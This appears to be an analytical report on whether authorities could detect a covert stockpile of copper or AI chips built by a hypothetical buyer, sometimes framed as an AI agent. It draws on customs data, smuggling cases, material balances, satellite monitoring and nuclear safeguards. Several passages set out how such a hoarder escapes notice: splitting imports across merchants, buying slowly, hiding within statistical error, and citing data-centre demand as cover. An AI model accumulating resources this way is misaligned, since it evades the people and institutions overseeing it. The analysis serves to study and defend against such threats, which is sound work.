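If Northgate imported all 1,000 containers itself, CBP could find them by searching for its importer number. The copper would be harder to trace to Northgate if ten merchants imported 100 containers each and sold it to Northgate after it arrived, because the customs records would correctly show ten importers. If the merchants had sold the copper before shipping it, the advance filings might show Northgate as the buyer or its warehouse as the delivery address, but someone would have to search for the connection.

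Tariff codes help with copper because one code covers most of the metal a hoarder would want. They are much less helpful with computers, since the same code can cover an ordinary office server and a server with eight advanced AI chips. An analyst might have to estimate the contents from the declared value and weight.

Goods in bonded warehouses and free zones, where owners can store imports before paying duty, can still be traced. Operators must keep stock records that customs can inspect, and American trade statistics include two import totals, only one of which counts goods when they enter this kind of storage. If 5,000 tonnes of copper enter a bonded warehouse, "general imports" rise by 5,000 tonnes at once, but "imports for consumption" do not rise until the owner takes the copper out. The gap between the totals can therefore reveal a build-up, but not who owns it.

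Customs records don't cover goods bought and kept within one country. Northgate could get its copper from American refineries and never file a declaration. A company in the EU also needs no customs declaration to move copper from Germany to Spain, although larger traders report such movements for statistics.

The public sees less trade data than customs does, and later. American trade figures usually appear about five weeks after the end of the month they cover, and they group shipments by product, country and customs district. By law, the statistics office may not reveal an individual company's declarations. The United States is unusually open about sea manifests, which data companies collect and sell, but importers can ask US Customs and Border Protection to withhold their names. The named recipient may also be a bank or a freight company.

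Exports are less thoroughly documented than imports in some respects. An American exporter generally has to report the foreign recipient, the value and any export control classification before a large shipment leaves. *Electronic Export Manifest for Vessel Cargo*, a 2026 CBP proposal, would require advance electronic shipping details for sea exports too, so officials could compare what the exporter reported with what the ship is carrying.

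### Two countries' records of the same trade

Every international shipment should appear in the records of at least two countries. Statisticians can therefore compare the exporter's records with the importer's, a method called mirror statistics. If Chile records 10,000 tonnes of copper exports to a country that records only 7,000 tonnes of copper imports from Chile, the 3,000-tonne difference needs an explanation.

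Differences between one country's export figures and another's import figures often have innocent explanations. A ship that leaves in December may arrive in January, so the two countries record the shipment in different years. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value, while exporting countries leave them out, so $100 million of exports might be recorded as $105 million of imports. Countries also differ in how they treat goods that pass through a third country, which can lead one of them to list a shipment under the wrong trading partner.

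China's recorded server imports from Malaysia exceed Malaysia's recorded server exports to China by more than freight costs can explain. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of these imports in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion difference is consistent with large-scale smuggling of AI chips, but doesn't prove it, since some of the servers may have travelled through another country or been legal to export. Chinese law does not ban the sale of chips that the United States restricts, so importers in China have little reason to hide the servers from Chinese customs, and any false declaration would have been made on export.

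This test found a discrepancy that neither country's figures would have revealed alone, but it was slow. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the analysis appeared on 17 September 2026, more than two and a half years after the start of the period it covered. The test would also miss a hoarder that declared its shipments truthfully. If Northgate declared every tonne in both Chile and Houston, the two records would match.

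### The copper rush of 2025

In February 2025, President Trump ordered an investigation that could lead to a tariff on copper. Traders began moving copper to the United States before a tariff took effect, and the price on Comex rose well above the price in London. After Trump announced a 50% tariff in July, the difference exceeded $2,500 a tonne. A trader who landed one 25-tonne container before the tariff began could have gained more than $62,500, before freight and other costs.

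The resulting shift in copper stocks was easy to see. Stocks in Comex warehouses rose from less than 100,000 tonnes at the start of the year to more than 200,000 by the end of July, while the LME's stocks fell sharply. At the end of July, Trump exempted refined copper from the tariff, and the Comex price fell by about a fifth in a day. But a later tariff on refined copper remained possible, and by the end of the year Comex warehouses held more than 400,000 tonnes.

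These figures showed where the copper was going but not who owned it. The public learned about the main traders from journalists and the companies themselves. In March, for example, Mercuria's head of metals, Kostas Bintas, said about 500,000 tonnes of copper were heading for the United States, compared with about 70,000 in a normal month.

The tariff was an obvious explanation for the rush, so the rush was poor evidence about any one buyer. If Northgate had imported its 25,000 tonnes that year, it would have accounted for only about 5% of the copper Bintas described, and most analysts would reasonably have assumed it was trying to profit from the tariff like everyone else. They could have told the difference only by seeing what Northgate did when the profit disappeared.

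### Restricted AI chips

Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to export its most advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rule in October 2023. The rule identifies chips mainly by their performance and also covers servers that contain them. Unlike shipping the copper, selling this hardware to a forbidden customer is illegal in itself, so officials have a reason to ask who owns it and where it is.

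The largest case so far involves servers from a manufacturer that press reports identify as Super Micro Computer. Prosecutors allege that Wally Liaw, a co-founder, and two associates had a company in Southeast Asia order servers in its own name, although most were meant for China. The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

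The manufacturer audited the customer in August 2025. The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers for the auditors to count, and later reused some of them for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. If this is true, the dummies could have fooled inspectors who were looking for the right goods at the right address.

The indictment alleges that the scheme began around October 2023 (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). Prosecutors filed it about two years and five months later, on 17 March 2026, and a court unsealed it two days after that (*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, 2026). Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor who worked with Liaw, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’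 pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

A smaller case took longer to lead to an arrest. On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company called EarthMade, for allegedly smuggling servers worth more than $300 million, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) dates the alleged shipments to 2023 and 2024. Prosecutors say that the servers went through Malaysia and Singapore with false documents about their final users, and that two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million in ten months. A bank might have noticed that these were unusually large payments for shipping companies to make to a computer seller.

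Some alleged schemes fail earlier. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three men with trying to get millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company and send them to China through Thailand, according to MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026).

### Megaspeed and the missing chips

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud computing company, shows how a seller can check a customer's stock. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia found servers containing about 86,000 chips at the company's sites. Comparing these figures is a simple material balance, which checks the stock found against opening stock plus inflows minus outflows. Megaspeed started with no chips, so if it had sold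 none, about 50,000 were missing.

The chips may not have gone to China. Nvidia might not have seen every site, and Epoch AI's estimate allows for the possibility that none did. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It also had a legal business renting computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese companies (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Those customers could use the chips over the internet without moving them to China.

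Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he had learned in 2024 of a US investigation into Megaspeed. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Nvidia later discovered Megaspeed did not want it to look at some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Huang also publicly acknowledged for the first time that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, which he had long denied. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls.

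Huang said Nvidia could not control how its chips moved through the supply chain and was learning about Megaspeed's possible affiliates from the press. Senators found this hard to believe, though Nvidia does depend on server makers, resellers and cloud companies to find out where its chips end up.

Outside investigators can sometimes trace trade routes and company ownership. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research organisation C4ADS, Kondi (2026) combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to identify routes by which restricted chips probably reach China. Kondi also mapped the ownership of a chip importer that had made $4.6 billion of purchases and was already under US scrutiny. The same method could in principle show that several copper importers have one owner, if somebody had a reason to look and the ownership records were good enough.

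| | Buying began | First warning to an authority | First compulsory measure | End of the holder's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers (alleged) | Around October 2023 | Before Commerce put a hold on shipments to the buyer | Commerce's hold, long before the charges of March 2026 | When the servers went on to customers in China |
| EarthMade (alleged) | 2023 | By 29 September 2026, the date of the indictment | Arrest on 1 October 2026 | When the servers went on to customers in China |
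| Megaspeed | 2023 | By 2024, when Huang learned of the US investigation | None known against the company; Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025 | Unresolved |

### How much smuggling the authorities miss

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Prosecutors and journalists have publicly alleged smuggling equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s, a little over two-fifths of the middle figure, though some allegations may be wrong and some of the chips may never have reached China.

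The estimate uses two methods. The first scales up the alleged cases to account for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by how much each one probably sells. The first gives a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. It is reassuring that the medians are close, but both methods give very wide ranges.

The detection rate is the weakest number. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about 25% of the chips that smugglers diverted, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%. It bases this partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, because undetected smuggling can't be counted directly. It sensibly argues for a fairly high rate because catching a repeat smuggler can reveal years of earlier shipments, but this kind of detection happens after the chips are gone.

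Other estimates are similar but not fully independent. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put the 2024 total at around 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the publication ChinaTalk extended that figure to 452,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's grey-market calculation also borrows from the CNAS model, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it looks.

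### Whether a list of controlled goods helps

Putting a good on a control list makes a hoard of it much easier to detect if the hoard crosses a restricted border, but makes little difference if it stays in the country where the goods were bought. This follows from what the chip controls require people to check.

With a controlled chip, the seller has to ask who will use it, the exporter may need a licence, and officials can inspect the goods after delivery. One $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory site inspection by Nvidia, according to a broker's account cited by Epoch AI. A copper merchant has no comparable duty to visit Northgate's warehouse. The threat of prison also gives employees and business partners a reason to talk to the authorities. Even so, the alleged smuggling at Super Micro lasted more than two years, and controls on a much cheaper and more common good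 would probably work less well.

The chip rules mostly concern where the chips go and who uses them, rather than how many one owner has. An American company could buy 10,000 advanced chips, install them in Texas and leave them idle without needing an export licence. An AI agent could also rent computing power remotely, and customs would have no shipment to record. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, complained in his opening statement that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

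The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025, a US export rule, would have let a buyer in most countries receive chips equivalent to up to about 1,700 H100s a year without an individual licence. To apply that limit, exporters and officials would have had to add up each buyer's orders from different sellers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule.

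Commerce has since said that shipments of advanced chips to five countries would require licences, with an exception for US-headquartered businesses, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). For other buyers, officials would receive the buyer's name and the quantity before the chips left, and could compare each application with the buyer's earlier ones.

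## Finding a hoard by statistics

Even if nobody connected Northgate Storage's purchases, an analyst could still compare how much copper refineries have produced with how much factories have used, because the difference must be somewhere. Nuclear inspectors use this method with some success in plants where they can measure the stock. World copper figures are much rougher, so Northgate's 25,000 tonnes would be too small to detect in them.

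### The copper account

When Nvidia compared the chips Megaspeed had imported with the chips at its sites, it was drawing up a material balance for one company. A country's balance for a commodity has more terms:

unexplained amount = production + imports − exports − use − rise in known stocks

Suppose a country refines 100,000 tonnes of copper in a month, imports 40,000 and exports 20,000, which leaves 120,000 tonnes. If its factories report using 105,000 and known stocks rise by 5,000, the other 10,000 tonnes are unexplained. They may be in a hoard, or the factories may have used more than they reported.

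For the whole world, imports and exports cancel out. The International Copper Study Group (ICSG), an intergovernmental body, publishes world production and use every month. In the first nine months of 2026, production was 21.587 million tonnes and use was 21.366 million, a surplus of about 222,000 tonnes, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Мировое производство рафинированной меди за девять месяцев выросло на 1,4%* (2026). To find the unexplained part of this surplus, an analyst would still have to subtract whatever went into known stocks. The best-measured stocks are those in exchange warehouses, which held 964,095 tonnes at the end of July, the most since 2003, according to Metal Radar's *Global copper market in 98kt surplus in H126* (2026).

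Use is the weakest term because China accounts for about 59% of the world total, and ICSG calculates China's "apparent" use from production, trade and reported stocks instead of surveying its factories. Any copper that stays in China and does not appear in a stock report therefore counts as used. If Northgate hid 10,000 tonnes near Shanghai, ICSG's figure for Chinese use would rise by 10,000 tonnes and no copper would appear to be missing.

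ICSG warns that unreported Chinese stocks "can markedly alter global supply-demand balances", as quoted in Recycling Today's *ICSG predicts copper surplus for 2025*. The group adjusts for one kind of unreported stock, the copper in China's bonded warehouses. No official figures exist for it, so ICSG averages two consultants' estimates, according to the table in its *World Refined Copper Production and Usage Trends*. The same table uses apparent figures for the European Union.

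American corn statistics have a similar blind spot, even though the Department of Agriculture surveys farms and commercial stores every quarter. The department measures exports and the corn used for ethanol, then puts most of the rest under "feed and residual". A hoarder's unreported corn would fall into that category too, where it would be indistinguishable from corn fed to livestock.

### How long a gap takes to show

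Even if someone measured copper use directly, the gap that hoarded copper left in the account would have to stand out from ordinary errors.

Let h be the amount that goes missing each month, and let σ be the standard deviation of the monthly error, roughly its typical size. After n months the hoard has added nh to the gap. If the monthly errors are independent, they partly cancel because some are positive and some negative. Their variances add up to nσ², so the typical size of the total error is σ√n. The hoard therefore grows in proportion to time, while the typical error grows only in proportion to the square root of time.

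An analyst might raise the alarm when the gap reaches z standard deviations. The hoard alone is that large when

nh = zσ√n, which gives n = (zσ/h)²

With z = 3, errors alone would produce a gap this large about once in 740 tries. If σ were 50,000 tonnes, for illustration, a hoard growing by 50,000 tonnes a month would reach the alarm level in 9 months, and one growing by 10,000 tonnes a month would take 225 months, or almost 19 years. Chance errors would trigger the alarm earlier than this in about half of cases and later in the other half.

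Halving the rate of buying quadruples the time it takes to detect the hoard, so a hoard built more slowly is larger when the analyst finds it. The fast hoard would have reached 450,000 tonnes by then, and the slow one 2.25 million tonnes.

### The size of the real errors

ICSG's revisions give a rough idea of the true σ. For January 2025 it first reported a deficit of 19,000 tonnes, according to SMM's *Global Refined Copper Market Saw a Supply Deficit of 19,900 mt* (2025). A month later it had changed this to a surplus of 90,000, as SMM's *Global Copper Cathode Market Experienced a Supply Surplus of 61,000 mt* (2025) records. By the following March the surplus was 60,000, in Metal Radar's *Global Copper Market in 16kt Surplus in Jan 2026* (2026). The later months of that year moved just as much (all figures are in thousands of tonnes):

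| Period in 2025 | First estimate | A year later | Change | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | −19 | +60 | +79 | SMM, Metal Radar |
| January–February | +150 | +192 | +42 | SMM, Metal Radar |
| January–March | +289 | +135 | −154 | SMM, Metal Radar |
| January–April | +233 | +47 | −186 | SMM, Metal Radar |
| January–June | +251 | +114 | −137 | Metal Radar, Metal Radar |
| January–September | +94 | +185 | +91 | SMM, ПРАЙМ |

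Each row includes the one before it, so subtracting each row's change from the next gives the revision for each new period, in thousands of tonnes: +79 for January, −37 for February, −196 for March, −32 for April, +49 for May and June together, and +228 for July to September. Squaring each revision, dividing it by the number of months it covers, averaging the six results and taking the square root gives a monthly σ of about 105,000 tonnes, twice the illustrative figure.

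That is probably too pessimistic for long periods, because some of the errors reversed. If they had been independent, a σ of 105,000 tonnes would have produced a typical revision of 315,000 tonnes over nine months, but the actual revision was 91,000. The full-year figures for 2024 suggest an intermediate σ. ICSG first put that year's surplus at 301,000 tonnes, according to Informist's *Global copper market in 301,000-tn surplus in 2024, output up 4.2%* (2025), and a year later at 69,000, according to Informist's *Global copper market surplus widens to 380,000 tn in 2025* (2026). Dividing the change of 232,000 tonnes by the square root of 12 gives a σ of about 67,000.

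| Hoard grows each month by | σ = 50,000 (illustrative) | σ = 67,000 (2024 revision) | σ = 105,000 (2025 revisions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 tonnes | 9 months | 16 months | 40 months |
| 10,000 tonnes | 19 years | 34 years | 83 years |

Northgate plans to finish in two years. To stand out by then, a hoard would have to reach zσ√24, which is about 1 million tonnes with the lower of the two real values of σ and 1.5 million with the higher. Those amounts are 40 to 60 times what Northgate's hoard would be.

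These estimates rest on a handful of revisions, which measure how much a figure changed rather than how far it was from the truth. If the earlier and later figures share a mistake, the revision doesn't show it. Comparing figures from different statistical bodies can reveal some of these mistakes. For January and February 2025, when ICSG first reported a surplus of 150,000 tonnes, the World Bureau of Metal Statistics reported a deficit of 58,500 tonnes, according to SMM's *Global Refined Copper Supply Deficit Reached 75,900 mt in February*. The two figures differ by more than eight times Northgate's entire hoard.

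### Errors that do not cancel

The formula is also optimistic because it assumes that errors are as likely to be positive as negative. If statisticians miss 20,000 tonnes of recycled copper every month, they will have missed 240,000 tonnes after a year and 480,000 after two. This error grows as fast as a hoard does, so waiting for more data doesn't help tell them apart.

An analyst who knew the size of the bias could subtract it, but usually knows it only roughly. If τ is the standard deviation of that uncertainty, the detection time becomes

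n = z²σ² / (h² − z²τ²)

When h is no larger than zτ, the formula has no solution, and the hoard never becomes detectable. With the illustrative σ of 50,000 tonnes and a τ of 10,000 tonnes, a hoard that grows by 50,000 tonnes a month would take 14 months to detect instead of 9, and one that grows by 30,000 tonnes or less would never be detectable.

World copper figures do seem to contain a bias of this kind. The ICSG table published in March 2024 makes it possible to calculate the unexplained amount for four years (in thousands of tonnes):

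| Year | Production minus use | Rise in reported stocks | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −281 | +21 | −302 |
| 2021 | −252 | −26 | −226 |
| 2022 | −447 | +163 | −610 |
| 2023 | −85 | −2 | −83 |

All four results are negative, so the world apparently used and stored more copper than it had. The total is about 1.2 million tonnes, or 25,000 a month. Owners may have been running down unreported stocks, or ICSG may have overestimated use. Four negative years in a row could also be chance, though that would be a fairly large coincidence. Whatever the cause, if a hoarder had also been taking 25,000 tonnes a month, and ICSG had not counted that metal as used, the account would have nearly balanced and looked more reliable than it did.

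The International Energy Agency's figures for 1997 and 1998 left more than 600 million barrels of oil unaccounted for, which the industry called the "missing barrels". Some analysts believed the oil was in unreported storage, mostly in developing countries. Others, including the investment banker Matthew Simmons, argued that it had never existed and that the agency had overestimated supply or underestimated demand. The gap was many times larger than most private buyers could create, but analysts argued about the statistics instead of searching for a hoarder.

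### Measuring stocks from above

Satellite pictures can replace some of this guesswork with direct measurement. Many crude oil tanks have a roof that floats on the oil, so as the tank empties, the roof sinks and the wall casts a longer shadow onto it. The wall's shadow on the ground outside gives the tank's full height. If the inner shadow is 6 metres long and the outer one is 15, the roof has sunk two-fifths of the way down and the tank is 60% full.

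In 2016 Orbital Insight, an American company that analyses satellite images, used this method to count about 2,100 oil tanks in China, roughly four times as many as a standard industry list contained, and estimated that they held some 600 million barrels. Outsiders had not been able to measure this stock before, because China had published only occasional figures for its strategic reserve.

Measuring a stock directly also prevents errors from accumulating month after month, as they do in estimates of production and use, because each new picture of a tank is a new measurement. If each survey of a country's tanks has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two surveys has a standard deviation of s√2, however far apart they are. The detection time is then z√2·s/h, which only doubles when the rate of hoarding halves. In an invented case where s is 5 million barrels and a hoard grows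 by 1 million barrels a month, satellites would reveal the hoard in about 21 months, while a balance with a monthly error of 5 million barrels would take 225 months.

The method suits oil much better than copper, though it does not cover oil in underground caverns or fixed-roof tanks. Copper is usually stored in warehouses, and enough to fill a small building could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Satellites can help estimate copper production. The British company Earth-i measures the heat of smelters to tell which are running. This might reduce σ, but it does not show where the metal goes next.

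Satellite monitoring had an early success with crops. After the Soviet wheat purchases of 1972, NASA and two other American agencies ran a programme to estimate foreign harvests from Landsat images. It estimated the 1977 Soviet wheat crop at about 91 million tonnes, compared with an official figure of 92 million. Knowing the size of a harvest helps to predict who will need to buy grain, but not who is storing more than they need. Even when images show a full tank or silo, someone still has to find out who owns the contents.

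### Nuclear material, where every holder must declare

Nuclear safeguards are the closest thing to a working system for finding a secret stock. Under the 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities (IAEA, 2022). Operators keep accounts of the material, governments report them, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations-linked body, weigh and sample the material to check.

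The basic sum is familiar:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". PB is the physical stock at the beginning of the period, X is everything that came in, Y is everything that went out, and PE is the physical stock at the end. If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 and ships 480, it should have 120. If inspectors find 117, the MUF is 3 kg.

This formula needs no estimate of use, because a plant must also record any material it consumes or discards. The IAEA divides facilities into "material balance areas" and applies the formula to each separately, which keeps the errors small.

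The same method would expose Northgate, which buys a little over 1,000 tonnes of copper a month and uses none. If somebody kept a copper account for each company that was accurate to within 50 tonnes a month, Northgate's stock would stand out in its first month, whereas it would take thousands of years to show up in the world account. An authority that collects invoices, as Italy's does, has some of the data for such an account, but no authority has the job of compiling one.

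The IAEA also decides in advance how much missing material matters and how quickly it wants to know. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses along the way. These are its standard values and its traditional timeliness goals, which it can now adapt to each country:

| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detection within |
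|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

No market regulator has published a comparable figure for copper or chips, so nobody has decided how large a private stock must be to matter.

Even with inspectors on site, accounting can miss a large loss of material. A large reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel, may handle 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1% measurement error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Marvin Miller, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated in 1990 that accounting alone could reliably detect a yearly loss from such a plant only if it was at least roughly 250 kg. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, seals and more frequent checks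 of the stock.

In January 2003 Japan announced that its Tokai reprocessing plant had 206 kg less plutonium than it should have had after 25 years of operation, about 3% of the total. Officials later cut the figure to 59 kg, mainly because more plutonium had gone into liquid waste than they had thought. Nobody found evidence of theft. At the Thorp plant in northern England, staff discovered in April 2005 that dissolved fuel containing about 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities, had leaked from a broken pipe into a sealed chamber. The leak had probably started the previous summer and went unnoticed for months, though the plutonium never left the building.

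Undeclared nuclear material is even harder to track. In one annual review from the early 2020s, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in 72 countries remained in peaceful use, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website. For 105 others, it reached that conclusion only for the material they had declared. In the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, its conclusions for 2024 covered only selected facilities, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports. Yet nuclear material should be easier to track than copper, which is in every building, because few companies handle nuclear material and it gives off radiation.

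### A hundred false alarms for one hoarder

Surveillance could also track individual buyers instead of total tonnage. A program could compare each company's purchases with its sales, storage space and past behaviour, and flag any that look unusual, though this is difficult because hoarders are rare.

Suppose one of 10,000 large copper buyers is a hoarder, and a surveillance program flags a hoarder 99% of the time and an honest buyer 1% of the time. The program will almost certainly flag the hoarder, but it will also flag about 100 of the 9,999 honest buyers, so only about one alert in a hundred will be correct.

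Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few hoarders. If the program flagged only 0.1% of honest buyers, there would be 10 false alarms, and about one alert in 11 would be right. Alternatively, a second test as good as the first, applied only to the flagged companies, would leave about one honest buyer and one hoarder, but only if the two tests were independent. A cable maker that stocked up before a strike would have high purchases, low sales and a full warehouse, so both tests might well flag it.

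Screening could still be useful. If checking an alert took an analyst two days, the first 100 would take 200 working days, or most of a year for one person. Avoiding missing a very large hoard would be worth that time, provided the authority only wants to ask questions. The alerts would be a poor basis for freezing a company's copper, since 99 of the 100 companies would be innocent. Similarly, financial firms in the United States send the Treasury more than 4 million reports of suspicious activity a year, and investigators follow up only some of them.

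The 99% is also a guess. Measuring how often a program catches AI hoarders requires known cases to test it on, and there are none. Designers could test it on past corners or simulated buyers, but a program trained to recognise trading like Hamanaka's might miss an AI that buys differently.

### Software that looks for odd trading

Exchanges and regulators have used automated alerts for decades and now add machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases instead of following rules written by people. Nasdaq introduced it on its US stock market in 2019, when its surveillance staff there were reviewing more than 750,000 alerts a year. In a later trial, generative AI gathered and summarised information about an alert, and Nasdaq's analysts estimated that investigations took 33% less time. This estimate does not measure how many cases the system missed.

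*Detecting Stock Market Manipulation Using Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2014), by Koosha Golmohammadi, Osmar Zaiane and David Díaz, compared several methods on American stocks that people had been prosecuted for manipulating. The best method caught 89% of the manipulated cases and cleared 83% of the normal ones. A hoarding detector that did as well would flag about 1,700 of the 10,000 copper buyers, and about one alert in 1,900 would lead to the hoarder, allowing for the 11% chance of missing it. Newer methods are surely better, but they would have to be far better to be useful here.

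Some years ago, *CFTC has 'incredible view' into markets* reported that the agency had automated tools for examining unusual trades and a surveillance branch of more than 50 people. In August 2025 the CFTC announced that it would replace a 1990s system with Nasdaq's software. CDO Magazine's *AI Powers CFTC Efficiency Gains Amid Staffing Cuts and Market Complexity* (2026) reports that the agency's AI tools help staff detect anomalies faster, but gives no figures for missed cases or false alarms.

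AI could plausibly help most with investigating the alerts. An investigator checking whether ten copper importers have the same owner must read company registers, shipping records and invoices in several languages. A language model can do much of that in an afternoon, which would make 100 alerts far easier to investigate. But it cannot make up for records that nobody collects, such as a list of Northgate's purchases from merchants.

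### Data centres as background noise

AI companies are buying enormous quantities of chips, electrical equipment and metal, so a large purchase looks less odd than it would have five years ago. Saying that the purchase was for a data centre would adequately answer most questions from a merchant. A widely quoted industry estimate is that a data centre needs about 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt of capacity, so a one-gigawatt site would need about 27,000 tonnes, slightly more than Northgate's whole hoard.

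The data-centre boom has a fairly small effect on the world copper account. The mining company BHP estimates that data centres use about half a million tonnes of copper a year, under 2% of the total. *Copper surplus to widen as refined output rebounds* (Jamasmie, 2026) reports that in October 2026 ICSG expected the world surplus to more than triple in 2027 despite demand from AI and data centres. But BHP's figure is uncertain. If it could easily be wrong by a fifth, the error could be 100,000 tonnes a year, or about 8,000 a month, and it would persist from one month to the next. By the formula for lasting bias, that error alone could conceal any hoard growing by less than about 25,000 tonnes a month.

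Traders can also readily explain prices by pointing to the boom. Copper cost $13,371 a tonne on 23 June 2026, 38% more than a year before, and S&P Global (2026) listed data-centre construction among the factors supporting demand. In November the price fell to a seven-month low, partly because of doubts about AI spending, according to The Northern Miner's *Copper falls below $13,000 as smelters chase supply* (2026). If a hoarder's buying had raised the price by a few hundred dollars between those dates, many analysts would have attributed the rise to AI companies.

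Forecasts are of little help in deciding what is normal. The Russian producer Nornickel expected a copper deficit of 118,000 tonnes for 2026, then changed its forecast to a surplus of 250,000 tonnes, according to the same S&P Global article. The change is almost 15 times the size of Northgate's hoard, though the new surplus equals only three days of world consumption.

A real data centre leaves traces that a warehouse full of copper does not. Its owner applies for planning permission and a grid connection, and orders cable and transformers more often than raw copper sheets. An investigator who already suspected Northgate could ask which site the metal was for. For chips, electricity use provides a further check. Ten thousand advanced AI chips need roughly 14 megawatts to run, including their servers and cooling. If a company has bought that many and its buildings draw 1 megawatt, most of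 the chips are idle.

Idle chips are not proof of a hoard either. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips in storage that it could not plug in because it lacked enough powered buildings ready to house them.

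## Stopping an accumulation, and how long it has taken

Exchanges and commodity regulators have strong powers over people who hold futures contracts, but much weaker ones over people who own only physical goods. They have sometimes broken up a dangerous futures position within a few months of the first warning. They did not make a lawful owner give up its metal or grain in any of the cases described so far.

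### From a phone call to an emergency order

Authorities usually start with a mild measure and try a harsher one if it fails, though the order is not fixed.

| Measure | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Phone call | Staff ask about the position or say that it worries them | Ferruzzi's soybeans, spring 1989 |
| Demand for an explanation | The holder has to say what the position is for | The FCA's questions to Mercuria, 2025 |
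| Forced lending | The holder must lend to traders who are short, at a capped price | Mercuria's aluminium, June 2025 |
| Lower limit | The holder must sell any contracts above a new maximum | Chicago soybeans, July 1989 |
| Higher margin | The holder must deposit more cash for each contract | Comex silver, February 1980 |
| Liquidation only | Traders may close positions but not open new ones | Comex silver, January 1980 |
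| Emergency order | The regulator tells the exchange what to do | Chicago wheat, March 1979 |

A Special Committee at the London Metal Exchange (LME) can order several of these measures. The LME's *Amendment to Lending Rules* (2025) says that in the months before June 2025 the committee had at times directed traders to reduce positions that were large compared with stocks.

Margin comes in two forms. Original margin is a deposit for each contract, which the exchange can raise. Variation margin is the daily payment that covers changes in price. A silver contract is for 5,000 ounces, so the buyer must pay $5,000 per contract if the price falls by $1 an ounce, and receives the same amount if it rises by $1.

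In an emergency, the CFTC can direct an exchange to do whatever the agency thinks necessary for "orderly trading in, or liquidation of, any futures contract". The legal definition of an emergency, quoted in the 1979 appeal ruling *Board of Trade of City of Chicago v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, covers actual or threatened manipulations and corners, government acts that affect a commodity, and other major disturbances that stop prices from reflecting supply and demand.

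The House Agriculture Committee's report on the *Futures Trading Act of 1982* lists the four times the CFTC has used this power: potatoes in 1976, coffee in 1977, wheat in 1979 and the embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1980. The embargo had nothing to do with any trader's position. The CFTC says the wheat case was the first time it closed a market to prevent manipulation. The exchange sued, but the appeals court held that judges should not second-guess the agency's finding of an emergency. The agency therefore has wide legal freedom to use the power but has mostly chosen not to. It did not use the power in the largest American silver case.

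### The Hunts' silver

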